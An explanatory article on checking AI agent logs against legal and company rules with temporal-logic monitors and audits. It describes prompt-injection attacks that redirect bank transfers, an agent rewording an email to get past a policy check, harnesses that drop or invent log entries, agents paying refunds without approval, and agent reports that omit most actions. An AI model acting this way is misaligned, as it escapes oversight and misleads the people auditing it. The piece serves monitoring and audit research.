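# Expressing legal and policy obligations as machine-checkable predicates over AI agent traces

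## What it means to check an agent's log against a rule

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step, such as reading a message or calling a tool like a mailbox or payment system, and uses the result to choose the next one. The software around the model can keep a log of these steps. Companies that run agents must obey laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and they also set their own rules, such as who must approve a refund. Engineers can write some of these duties as exact conditions that a program checks against the log. For other duties, nobody has found such a condition, or the log lacks the facts needed to check it.

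The method comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks a system by observing what it does instead of analysing its design in advance. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) recommends it for systems that the observer has no reliable model of. Language-model agents are such systems. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) points out that the same agent can comply with the GDPR in one conversation and break it in the next, with no change to its code, prompt or model.

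### The shop log

Take a customer-service agent in an online shop. Its log holds eight steps:

1. Ana, a customer, consents to marketing.
2. The agent proposes an 80-euro refund on order 17.
3. A manager approves the refund on order 17.
4. The agent pays that refund.
5. Ana withdraws her consent.
6. The agent emails Ana: "offer ends tonight".
7. The agent pays a 300-euro refund on order 18, with no approval in the log.
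8. Ana asks the shop to erase her data.

Each line is an *event*, one logged step of the run, and the events in order make up the *trace*. A *predicate* is a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false for a given trace. "The trace contains a refund payment above 200 euros" is a predicate, and event 7 makes it true. The smallest conditions inside a predicate are its *atoms*. "This event is a refund payment" is an atom that is true only of events 4 and 7.

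Checking a log requires deciding which atoms are true of each event. Kahani and colleagues use a table that assigns each tool a purpose, so any call to the marketing email tool counts as marketing. We assume the shop's agent used that tool to send the email in event 6. If it had used an ordinary mail tool, a person or a program would first have to read the text and classify it.

An agent can reach the same goal in several ways, and a predicate has to accept every permissible one. *MANTRA* (2026), a system that generates compliance tests for agents, therefore defines acceptable traces by the calls they must contain, the calls they must not contain, and the order of calls that depend on each other. In one of its scenarios, an employee wants a computer screen that is already in stock, so any trace that contains a purchase order fails, whatever else the agent did.

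Now take four rules for the shop:

- **Consent:** the agent sends marketing to a customer only while her consent stands.
- **Approval:** the agent pays a refund only after a manager has approved that refund.
- **Erasure:** once a customer has asked for erasure, no later event discloses her data.
- **Honesty:** the agent sends no deceptive messages.

A checker returns a *verdict* on each rule: satisfied, violated or not yet decided. If a rule is violated, the checker should also return a *witness*, the events that show why. For example, *VIGIL* (2026), a checker for agent runs, reports a run as safe, or as unsafe together with the offending events.

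The shop's agent violated the consent rule, and events 5 and 6 are the witness. It also violated the approval rule. Event 4 complies because of event 3, but nothing in the log approves the payment in event 7. This witness is weaker evidence than a pair of events because it depends partly on a missing approval. The approval may be missing because no manager gave it or because the log is incomplete. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) accepts a missing approval as proof of a violation only if the record that should hold it is complete for that period. Otherwise the claim remains undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

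The verdict on the erasure rule is "not yet decided". Ana's request is the last event, so the agent has had no opportunity to break the rule but still might. Bollig defines the verdict as true if the rule holds in every run compatible with the events so far, false if it fails in every such run, and not yet decided otherwise. As long as the shop's agent can act again, a checker can find that the agent has violated the erasure rule but not that it has satisfied it. An auditor who knows that the run has ended can decide whether the agent complied.

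The honesty rule remains undecided for a different reason, which waiting will not fix. The log contains the words "offer ends tonight" but not the offer's end date. Bollig gives a small formal example of this problem, in which the observer cannot see the error and runs with and without it look identical from outside, so no number of further observations can distinguish them. A logged end date would show whether the email was false, but whether it was deceptive also depends on matters such as belief and effect, which a log of actions does not contain.

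Even when a program can decide a rule, the verdict depends on the rule's exact wording. The consent predicate of Kahani and colleagues requires an earlier consent event for the same purpose. Read literally, it passes the email in event 6 because event 1 is such an event, even though Ana had withdrawn her consent by then. The approval rule has a similar problem. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a formal checker. In one test, any earlier approval in the same run was enough to clear a risky action. By that standard, the manager's approval of order 17 would also clear the payment on order 18.

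### Live monitoring and later audit

A *monitor* evaluates a predicate while the agent works, updating its verdict as each event arrives. An *audit* evaluates the predicate on a stored trace after the agent has finished. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017), which calls these approaches online and offline, explains that an offline check interferes with the system only through logging, whereas an online check inevitably slows it down. However, an online check can intervene while the agent is still working.

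The monitor that Kahani and colleagues built sits between the agent and its tools. It forwards, redacts or blocks each event. Redacting might mean removing personal data that the task does not need. The monitor also keeps two traces. The agent continues from the accepted trace, which contains what got through. The audit trace records every event the monitor received, including blocked attempts and the verdict on each, for a compliance reviewer to read later.

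In the shop, a monitor of this kind with correctly worded rules would have stopped the email in event 6 and the payment in event 7, and the audit trace would show both only as blocked attempts. An audit of the existing log finds the same two violations, but only after Ana has read the email and the 300 euros have left the account.

### Four classes of rules

Kekatos and colleagues sort policies for agents by what a checker has to look at. The table applies their four classes to the shop.

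| What the rule depends on | Name of the class | Example for the shop | Result on the shop log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current action alone | Action-local | No refund above 200 euros | Violated at event 7 |
| Data from earlier events | Relational history-dependent | A manager has approved this refund | Violated at event 7 |
| Elapsed time | Metric history-dependent | The approval is less than 24 hours old at payment | No verdict on event 4: the log has no clock times |
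| The meaning of text | Content-semantic | No deceptive messages | No verdict |

Most safeguards now in use for agents are action-local or store at most a flag from earlier in the session. Kekatos and colleagues show what these safeguards miss with two runs of a banking agent that make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the other, an attacker has planted an instruction in an email, and the money goes to an account that appears only in that email. The two runs can't be distinguished from the final call alone. A rule that flagged every transfer made without an approval caught 79.2% of the successful attacks on the banking agent and also fired on 44% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account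 data caught 70% and fired on 24%. Those two false-alarm rates come from just 25 harmless runs, but the narrower rule also produced fewer false alarms on 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models, removing 75 and adding none.

None of the three public benchmarks examined records clock times, so rules about elapsed time had to be tested on logs written for the purpose. One such rule allows an agent to export data only if the consent is less than 24 hours old. The checker passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical export made 48 hours after consent.

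The method cannot check rules about the meaning of text, which cover much of what people worry about. In STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks that chain together individually harmless tool calls, Kekatos and colleagues put about 29% of cases in the category that needs such rules. They also tried their generic rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records with safety labels, where most unsafe cases involve problems such as bad advice, misinformation or leaked private details. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than chance.

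### Why people want checkable predicates

One advantage is that the verdict is repeatable. A human or language model judge may score the same conversation differently on different days, but a program checking a fixed predicate against a fixed trace returns the same answer every time. Different programs should also agree. Kahani and colleagues wrote one policy in three languages and got the same result on every event of every trace. Kekatos and colleagues ran their rules on the STAC benchmark through four checkers, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and all four flagged the same 347 attacks. But this consistency applies only after the events have been labelled, and the labelling affects the results. When Kekatos and colleagues changed how they sorted tools into categories such as "financial" or "destructive", the share of successful attacks they detected on another benchmark,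 AgentDojo, varied between 69% and 80%.

Checking an agent's actions against a rule may also make it possible to block an action before it does harm. AgentDojo contains recorded attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Among 1,931 successful attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the generic rules of Kekatos and colleagues fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. A monitor that inspects each call before it runs could have intervened in the first two groups, about 70% of the total. This estimate comes from replayed logs, and nobody reran the agents with a monitor in place. The rules also fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, and the researchers consider them suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking actions.

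Kahani and colleagues ran their monitor live against hostile prompts. No attack succeeded when the event labels were perfect, and at most 12% succeeded when the researchers corrupted a tenth of the labels. A consent attack counted as successful if a marketing call went through without prior consent, which is almost word for word what the monitor's predicate forbids. The zero success rate therefore confirms that the monitor does what its predicates specify, but it is little evidence that those predicates capture the GDPR.

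Another reason to check logs is that a company in a regulated industry may have to prove afterwards why its agent made a decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) is by consultants who used agents to check the identities of applicants for consumer credit. US law requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. The consultants turned this and other duties into five control rules, each a predicate over the events that share a case number. One rule requires that the agent used only tools permitted for its task, and another that it applied the policy version currently in force. Internal audit, rather than an attack, revealed two of the worst failures in their deployment. The agents had been following an outdated policy, and nobody could match the tool logs to the decisions they belonged to.

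Predicates might also let a company report a verdict without handing over the log. A customer-service log contains names, addresses and private messages, while a verdict is a single word and a witness can be a pair of event numbers. A regulator or a business customer could agree on the predicate in advance and receive only the result. They would have to trust that the log was complete, and Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that the company's own records cannot justify that trust. If the agent's operator writes the only record, it can leave out a violating action without changing the other entries, so no sound procedure can confirm that all actions complied. Digital signatures do not help, because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao's remedy is a second record from a system outside the operator's control, such as a mail gateway, which keeps only the fields that the rule needs.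 One authenticated action without an approval is enough to prove a violation, if the record of approvals is complete.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires systems that it classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (Article 12). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, paragraph 6 requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions must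 keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Neither duty applies yet. A regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the original date of August 2026. Its official text on EUR-Lex sets new dates for Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness;
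- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under the EU legislation listed in Annex I.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered by the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to. An agent that handles refunds for a shop would probably not be high-risk.

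Both articles require records, but neither prescribes a method of checking them. The Act comes closest to listing specific fields for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. For all other high-risk systems, as Zhao observes, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could store every event for six months and still be unable to tell which refund a manager approved.

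## What the log must record before a rule can be checked

The eight events in the shop log are tidier than an agent's raw log. The harness, the software that runs an agent and carries messages between the model and its tools, stores the text of each message and the name, arguments and result of each tool call. In this raw log, "the agent pays an 80-euro refund" might appear as a call to a tool named `issue_credit` with an order number and an amount. A program or a person has to turn that call into an event of a known type before a rule about refunds can apply to it.

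Kekatos and colleagues' program classifies tool calls by looking for keywords in the tool's name. "delete" or "cancel" marks a destructive action, "send_money" or "payment" a financial one, and "confirm" or "approve" an approval. Every run in STAC is an attack, and one consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two match no keyword, so the program drops them, and the checker receives an approval followed by a destructive action. The attack therefore satisfies a rule that requires approval before deletion.

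Small errors in the keywords used to classify tool calls can change many verdicts. The fragment "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched "slack", so 595 calls that added people to a Slack workspace or removed them counted as approvals and stopped the rules from flagging violations for the rest of the run. "Transaction" matched tools that only look up past transactions, so those lookups counted as payments. Fixing these errors and a similar one raised the share of successful AgentDojo attacks that the rules flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%, and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. The corrected keywords agreed with hand labels on 47 of 54 tools.

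### What a missing field does

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish actions that a log mentions from actions that an auditor can reconstruct. If a log notes a database query but omits its arguments and the data it returned, the auditor knows that a query ran but little else. The paper also proves that if a field needed to decide a rule is missing from every step that could bear on the rule, including approvals, nobody can decide the rule from that log, however many events it holds.

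Suppose the shop's log recorded approvals without order numbers. Two approvals followed by two refunds might mean that the manager approved both refunds, or that she approved order 17 twice and never saw order 18. An auditor can sometimes learn part of the answer by counting. If the log shows one approval and two refunds, and each approval covers only one refund, the auditor knows that a refund went out unapproved but not which one.

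Missing steps can also prevent an auditor from checking a rule. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions, but not the policy check that blocked a first version of the email, the agent's rewording, or a person's approval of the second version. The auditor therefore can't tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get round the check. Markers at the start and end of each phase might help an auditor tell whether a retry never happened or went unrecorded, though Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

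Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event. They don't define each one, so the middle column below gives one interpretation of the fields.

| Field | What it records | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | Clock time | The approval is less than 24 hours old at payment |
| actor | Who took the step | A manager, not the agent, approved the refund |
| tool | The tool called | The agent uses only tools permitted for its task |
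| action | The type of step | Any rule that mentions payments, approvals or disclosures |
| object | The order, file or record affected | The approval is for this order |
| recipient | Who receives the money or message | The agent pays only known payees |
| source | Where a value came from | The account number came from account data, not from an email |
| approval_id | The approval that covers the step | No two refunds share an approval |
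| session_id | The run the step belongs to | The payee was known before this session began |
| state_before | The object's condition before the step | The agent refunds only orders marked "returned" |
| state_after | The object's condition after the step | An erased customer record is empty |
| trust_domain | Which systems the data came through | Only the company's own systems can establish a known payee |

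The list has no field for an amount or a purpose. The shop would need to add fields to check its 200-euro limit and its consent rule, unless it recorded that information in one of the existing twelve.

Recording the fields should add little overhead, because the harness already has the information when it calls a tool. Nian and colleagues describe a gateway, Aegis, that checks each call before it runs and stores a signed record of its arguments, output, time and outcome. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

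A log can also record too much, which slows the system and accumulates personal data. *Foundations for Auditing Assurance*, by Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka, defines a correct log relative to a specification of what to record. LS(τ) is the information the specification requires about a run τ, ⌊L⌋ is the information in the log L, and X ≤ Y means that Y contains at least the information in X. The log is complete if LS(τ) ≤ ⌊L⌋ and sound if ⌊L⌋ ≤ LS(τ), so a log that is both contains exactly the required information. The paper's example is a hospital where staff can override access controls in an emergency. Nobody can predict whose data will leak, so the specification requires the log to record every patient file read after an override and who used the override.

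Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues also state that major health record systems log too little to determine compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They cite a 2012 study by King, Smith and Williams, *Modifying without a Trace*, which assessed three open-source systems against 16 general kinds of event and 58 test cases for specific actions, such as viewing a diagnosis. The same group repeated the assessment on two open-source systems and a proprietary one. Williams, Vouk and Halladay report in *Use of Affordable Open Source Systems by Rural/Small-Practice Health Professionals* (2012) that OpenEMR recorded 62.5% of the general events and passed 63.8% of the test cases. The other two each recorded less than 19% of the events and passed less than 11% of the tests.

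These assessments measured whether a user could later deny an action, not whether an auditor could check a particular HIPAA rule. The inference to HIPAA is still reasonable, because an auditor cannot check a rule about who may view a diagnosis if the log omits who viewed it. But the figures are old and cover only a handful of systems. The US certification rule in *Auditing actions on health information* (2024) requires certified systems to record actions on health data by default, to be unable to change or delete log entries, and to detect whether anyone has altered the log.

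### Replaying recorded attacks

For their replay study, Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one class of risky action:

- destroying or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection;
- committing money;
- sending data out;
- changing a setting or operating a device.

The rules were written in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which can express conditions on order, time and data, and checked with MonPoly, an existing MFOTL monitor. A run counts as flagged if any of the five rules fires. The AgentDojo rows cover GPT-4o and count only attacks that succeeded.

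| Recorded runs | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC, 483 attacks | 71.8% | None in the set |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| AgentDojo, office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| R-Judge, 571 records | 23.6% | 16.3% |

In the banking row, the rules caught nearly every attack because they fired on nearly everything, including most of the legitimate work. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the condition "unless someone approved this earlier" never held, and each rule only checked for a risky type of action. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. Approvals are also rare in the other two collections, appearing in 6 of the 483 STAC runs and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. None of the three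 collections records clock times.

Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone. The user never gets a turn to approve anything, so better parsing would not find the missing approvals. STAC runs average 2.61 user messages. A loose search of their text finds approval language in 70 runs, but it comes before the harmful step in only three.

Kekatos and colleagues then counted approvals in τ-bench, a collection of airline and retail customer-service tasks whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. Of its 1,980 runs, which average 7.08 user messages, 88.7% contain a change and 52.5% contain words of permission before the change. The search therefore found no permission in about four in ten of the runs with a change, either because the agent skipped the confirmation or because the search missed it.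 All of the permissions it did find answer a message in which the agent made no tool call, so they look like replies to a proposal. This suggests that the shortage of approvals in attack collections comes from how researchers build them, and that conversations in which the user and agent reply to each other can contain the approvals a rule needs. Whether the rule would then separate attacks from ordinary work remains untested, because τ-bench has no attacks.

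Some AgentDojo logs contain enough history for a more precise rule, such as one that flags only transfers to unknown payees. On the banking tasks, this rule lowered the false alarm rate by 20 percentage points compared with the broader payment rule, but it also lowered the detection rate by about nine points. By construction, the additional attacks it missed were those that paid someone already in the account data. The broader rule fired 1.8 times as often on successful attacks as on harmless runs, and the narrower rule fired 2.9 times as often. False alarms fell for 20 of 22 models and did not change for the other two.

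A similar rule for office email, which fires only on recipients absent from the user's contacts and calendar, cut false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% but also lowered detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. With both refinements in the full set of five rules, false alarms across all AgentDojo tasks fell from 29% to 24.2%, and detection barely changed. The gain is smaller than for the individual rules because harmless runs often trigger one of the other rules. Planted text can mislead a check on where a value came from, but tying values to lookups the agent had actually made closed the gap the researchers tested.

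Kekatos and colleagues treat the R-Judge result as an upper bound on what any check of an agent's actions can achieve, since most of the unsafe records in R-Judge are unsafe because of the content of a text. The bound is loose because it comes from five general rules applied to logs with almost no approvals, and a more specific rule can do better on some records. In one record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. A rule requiring consent before permanent access caught this violation, which the general rules had missed.

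### Who writes the record

An agent's report of its work cannot replace a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 coding sessions and finds that the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions the agent had executed. Any summary leaves things out, and the median session had 59 actions while the median report made four claims. But about a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as all tests passing, and a log of actions is often not enough to confirm those claims.

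The log also usually comes from a single source. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, can leave tool calls out of its log, for example. If the model sends several calls at once, or one with an argument that the harness rejects, SWE-agent refuses the reply and records neither the reply nor the refusal. It omitted calls this way in 19 of 28 runs. The entries it did record were all true, but nothing in the record showed that calls were missing.

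Sealing a log with a hash chain can reveal later edits, but not entries that were false when written. In a hash chain, each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before. Dai and colleagues gave a harness such a chain, then made the harness omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified on all 28. Even with careful reading, Claude Sonnet 5 identified only 49% of subtly altered records, and a panel of people 37%.

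An agent's record of its own approvals is especially weak evidence, because the party that needed permission is also the one reporting that it was given. Zhao works through an invented firm whose document agent sends emails, and which states that "a person approves every external email". To make the statement checkable, Zhao first fixes four things:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and period covered;
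- the records required, with a named writer for each;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim then becomes that before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had given permission that named the recipient and the exact attachment. Three systems hold the records: the agent, an authorization server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that delivers the emails.

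| Email | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three agree on recipient and attachment, and the server logged the permission before sending | Complies |
| Second | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission | Violates the policy |
| Third | The agent's entry names no permission, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
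| Fourth | The gateway delivered an email from the agent's account that the agent's signed log omits | Undecidable: a person may have used the account |

The second email alone disproves the claim for March. Proving the claim would take much more, and Zhao sets out three conditions. The first, coverage, requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through. The second, authorization, requires an independent record of approval for the details that matter, here the recipient and the attachment. Third, the auditor must test separately whether the log is complete and whether anyone has altered it.

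The proof for approvals compares two possible histories with identical independent records. In one, a person approved the email. In the other, nobody did, but the agent logged a confirmation anyway. A procedure that reads only the independent records must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for the second, so a sound procedure can never return it for either. By this standard, the `confirm_for_deletion` call in STAC does not prove that a person consented. The permissions in τ-bench are better evidence because they come from the user's side of the conversation, but they still reach the auditor through the harness's record.

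Zhao assumes that the independent writers are accurate and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues dropped the second assumption. They kept a separate ledger of all traffic between harness and model and of every process that ran, then compared it with the harness's record. They treated anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as an invention or a change. Using comparison rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped calls.

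A harness can also give the model false text, which then enters the ledger. Dai and colleagues made a harness report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in the record. The ledger's entry for the test process included its exit code, which revealed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a sandbox with an honest operator. To guard against a dishonest operator, the auditor would need records that the operator does not hold. The model provider had such records, and its stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs matched the ledger exactly. For the shop, the payment processor and the mail provider could supply such records.

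*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes building the separate log writer into the agent's connection to its tools. The tools accept calls only from a proxy, which checks each call against a signed document setting out what the agent may do, with which arguments and for how long. The proxy then logs the decision and can store fingerprints of sensitive values instead of the values. Racioppi has not yet published measurements. An operator who controls the proxy could still suppress entries before an outside timestamp fixes them.

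### When several agents share the work

When several agents work at once, each produces its own sequence of events, and only the messages between agents connect the sequences. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a software team in which one agent runs tests, another looks for security flaws and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge a change. The tester reports a pass, then finds a failure and sends a second message, but the committer merges the change before that message arrives.

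In a log sorted by the time of sending, the failure comes before the merge, so the merge looks like a violation. But the committer could not have known about the failure. Bollig therefore orders events by possible influence. One event precedes another if the same agent did it earlier, if it sends a message that the other receives, or if a chain of such steps connects them. No chain connects the failure and the merge, so neither precedes the other. The result is a partial order, because some pairs of events have no order.

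To track this order, each agent keeps a counter for every agent in the group, including itself. Each counter records how many of that agent's events could have influenced the agent keeping the count. An agent attaches its counters to each message it sends. For each counter, the receiver keeps the larger of its own value and the value in the message, then adds one to the counter for itself to count the receipt. When the committer merges, its counter for the tester does not yet include the failure.

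The wording of a rule decides which order of events matters. Bollig's example violates "Merge only if no test has failed" but satisfies "Merge only if you have seen a pass and no later failure", provided that the pass is for the version to be merged, which Bollig's rule also checks. The shop would face the same choice of wording if one agent handled Ana's messages and another sent the marketing. An email sent just after she withdrew consent would break the consent rule as written, even if the marketing agent had not yet received word of the withdrawal. An auditor can establish whether that agent could have known only if the log links each received message to the event that sent it. The twelve fields of Kekatos and colleagues include a time and an actor, but none specifically for that link.

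Bollig uses the partial order while the agents are running, so the committer can evaluate the rule before merging. Bollig gives a machine-checked proof that the value each agent computes locally is correct for the events that could have influenced it. Evaluating the merge rule took at most 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The largest test, with eight agents and a rule of 128 conditions on 128 different variables, added 58 kilobytes to each message.

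## Temporal logic for rules about order and time

The rule "Pay a refund only after approval" does not specify whether one approval can cover two payments or how old the approval may be. Temporal logic replaces phrases like "only after" with a few operators that have exact truth conditions. In 1977, the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using it to reason about programs. Its most common version is linear temporal logic (LTL).

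An LTL formula starts from atoms, which are true or false at each event. Atoms can be combined with "and", "or", "not" and an arrow, where `a → b` is false only when `a` is true and `b` is false. Four more operators connect one event to others. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and i is the position of an event in the trace.

| Operator | True at event i if | A rule for the shop |
|---|---|---|
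| `always φ` | φ is true at event i and every later event | `always (not big_refund)`: no refund exceeds 200 euros |
| `eventually φ` | φ is true at event i or some later event | `eventually erased`: the agent erases the data at some point |
| `next φ` | φ is true at event i + 1 | `always (withdrawn → next confirmed)`: the agent confirms a withdrawal of consent in the very next event |
| `φ until ψ` | ψ is true at event i or some later event, and φ is true at every event from i up to that one | `(not paid) until approved`: no refund goes out before the first approval |

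A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first event. The shop log breaks the first rule at event 7. It also breaks the `next` rule, because Ana withdraws her consent in event 5 and event 6 is a marketing email. It satisfies the `until` rule despite the unapproved payment in event 7, because that rule's requirement ends with the manager's approval in event 3. An `until` formula also requires its second part to come true at some point, so a shop where no manager ever approved a refund would break the rule even if it never paid one. A variant called weak until doesn't require the second part to come true.

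The meaning of the `next` operator depends on what counts as a step in the trace. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) count only the agent's actions as steps and attach each tool's result to the call that produced it. If each result were a separate step, a rule about the agent's next action would need different wording.

### Judging a log that has stopped

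The truth conditions for LTL, as Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, set them out, apply to runs that never end. A log always stops somewhere. One way to deal with this is to use the three verdicts and leave a rule undecided while later events could still change the answer. This works well for a ban, since nothing that happens after event 7 can undo a 300-euro refund. It works badly for a rule that every erasure request is eventually followed by erasure:

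`always (asked → eventually erased)`

The shop's original erasure rule forbids disclosures after a request, while this one requires the agent to carry out the erasure. The next event could always be the erasure that an outstanding request is waiting for, and an agent that has handled every request so far could still leave a later one unanswered forever. The verdict is therefore "not yet decided" after every event, so a company that never erased anything would never receive a verdict of "violated".

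The other way is to treat the end of the log as the end of the run. In this version, called LTL on finite traces (LTLf), `eventually` means "before the log ends". Xiao and colleagues use both ideas. While the agent is running, their checker separates permanent verdicts, which no continuation could change, from current verdicts, which would become final if the run stopped now. An unanswered request is a current violation, which becomes final if the session closes before it is answered.

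This makes the verdict depend on when the company considers a session over. If the shop erases customer data in a nightly job after the chat has closed, a check of the chat log alone will wrongly report a violation.

### Rewriting the rule after each event

A monitor could reread the whole log whenever an event arrives. Progression avoids this by replacing the formula, after each event, with a new formula for the rest of the run. Alamdari and colleagues use it in TRAC, their system for monitoring and auditing language-model agents. The rewriting works as follows:

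- an atom becomes true or false, depending on the event;
- `always φ` becomes "φ rewritten, and `always φ`";
- `eventually φ` becomes "φ rewritten, or `eventually φ`";
- `next φ` becomes φ;
- `φ until ψ` becomes "ψ rewritten, or both φ rewritten and `φ until ψ`".

The monitor then simplifies the result. The rule is satisfied if only "true" remains, violated if only "false" remains, and not yet decided otherwise.

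Let R stand for `always (asked → eventually erased)`. In events 1 to 7 nobody asks for erasure, so the part in brackets is true each time and the formula stays R. In event 8 Ana asks, so `asked` is true and `erased` is false. The part in brackets becomes `true → (false or eventually erased)`, which simplifies to `eventually erased`. The monitor must also keep R for later requests. Suppose the log then continues with three more events.

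| Event | Formula for the rest of the run | Verdict if the run ended here |
|---|---|---|
| 7. The agent pays the refund on order 18 | R | Satisfied |
| 8. Ana asks for erasure | `eventually erased` and R | Violated |
| 9. The agent tells Ana that it has received her request | `eventually erased` and R | Violated |
| 10. The agent erases Ana's data | R | Satisfied |
| 11. Ben, another customer, asks for erasure | `eventually erased` and R | Violated |

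At event 10, `eventually erased` becomes `true or eventually erased`, which simplifies to `true` and drops out. R never drops out, so the three-valued verdict stays "not yet decided" throughout.

Xiao and colleagues use the more common technique, which is to compile the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state at each event. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because a person can read the remaining formula as a list of outstanding duties, and an operator can add a rule during a run without recompiling anything. TRAC's witness consists of the events that changed the formula, here events 8, 10 and 11.

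If the event labels are correct, TRAC never reports a violation that a later event could repair. But it can fail to detect that a formula's outcome is already settled. For example, no run can satisfy `(always approved) and (eventually not approved)`, but progression leaves this formula unchanged as long as every event is approved, so TRAC reports no violation. Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier research that found such formulas rare in practice.

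Once a formula becomes false it stays false, so the basic version of TRAC reports only the first violation. A second version restores the original formula after each verdict, but it can miss later violations of some rules. One such rule bans disclosures after an erasure request: `always (asked → always (not disclosed))`. Ana's request adds `always (not disclosed)` to the formula, and the first disclosure makes the whole formula false. The reset then restores the original formula without the part her request added, so a second disclosure of her data would not be reported.

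### Looking back with "once" and "since"

Many company rules permit an action based on something that has already happened, and past operators express these rules directly. `once φ` is true at event i if φ is true at i or at an earlier event. `φ since ψ` is true at event i if ψ is true at some event j, which is i or earlier, and φ is true at every event after j up to and including i. A monitor can evaluate both operators as soon as an event arrives, because they depend only on events already in the log.

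At event 6, `once consented` is true because Ana consented in event 1, so a rule that requires only this would allow the marketing email. A rule that requires `(not withdrawn) since consented` would block the email, because Ana withdrew her consent in event 5.

### Adding orders, amounts and time limits

A first attempt at the approval rule uses the same operator: `always (paid → once approved)`. Like the test by Kekatos and colleagues, this formula accepts any earlier approval, so the shop log satisfies it. The rule about erasure requests has the same weakness. If Ben had requested erasure at event 9, his request and Ana's would both have produced the formula `eventually erased`, and erasing Ana's data would have satisfied both.

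LTL is propositional, so each atom is simply true or false and cannot take an order number, a customer or an amount as a parameter. An engineer could define a separate atom for each combination of values, such as `approved_17_80`, but the list of atoms must be finite and complete before monitoring starts. A thousand orders, with refunds of up to 300 euros in steps of one cent, would need 30 million approval atoms, and these would not cover any orders placed later.

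Xiao and colleagues' monitor can save a value from an earlier event, and an atom can then test whether an argument of the current call equals it. This would work for the shop as long as only one approval was open at a time. If a manager approved order 17 and then order 18 before the agent paid either, a slot for the latest approved order would contain only 18, and the monitor would reject a legitimate payment on 17.

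Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) solves the problem by letting events carry values and formulas carry variables. Event 7 becomes `pay(18, 300)`, and the approval rule becomes:

`always, for all o and a: pay(o, a) → once approve(o, a)`

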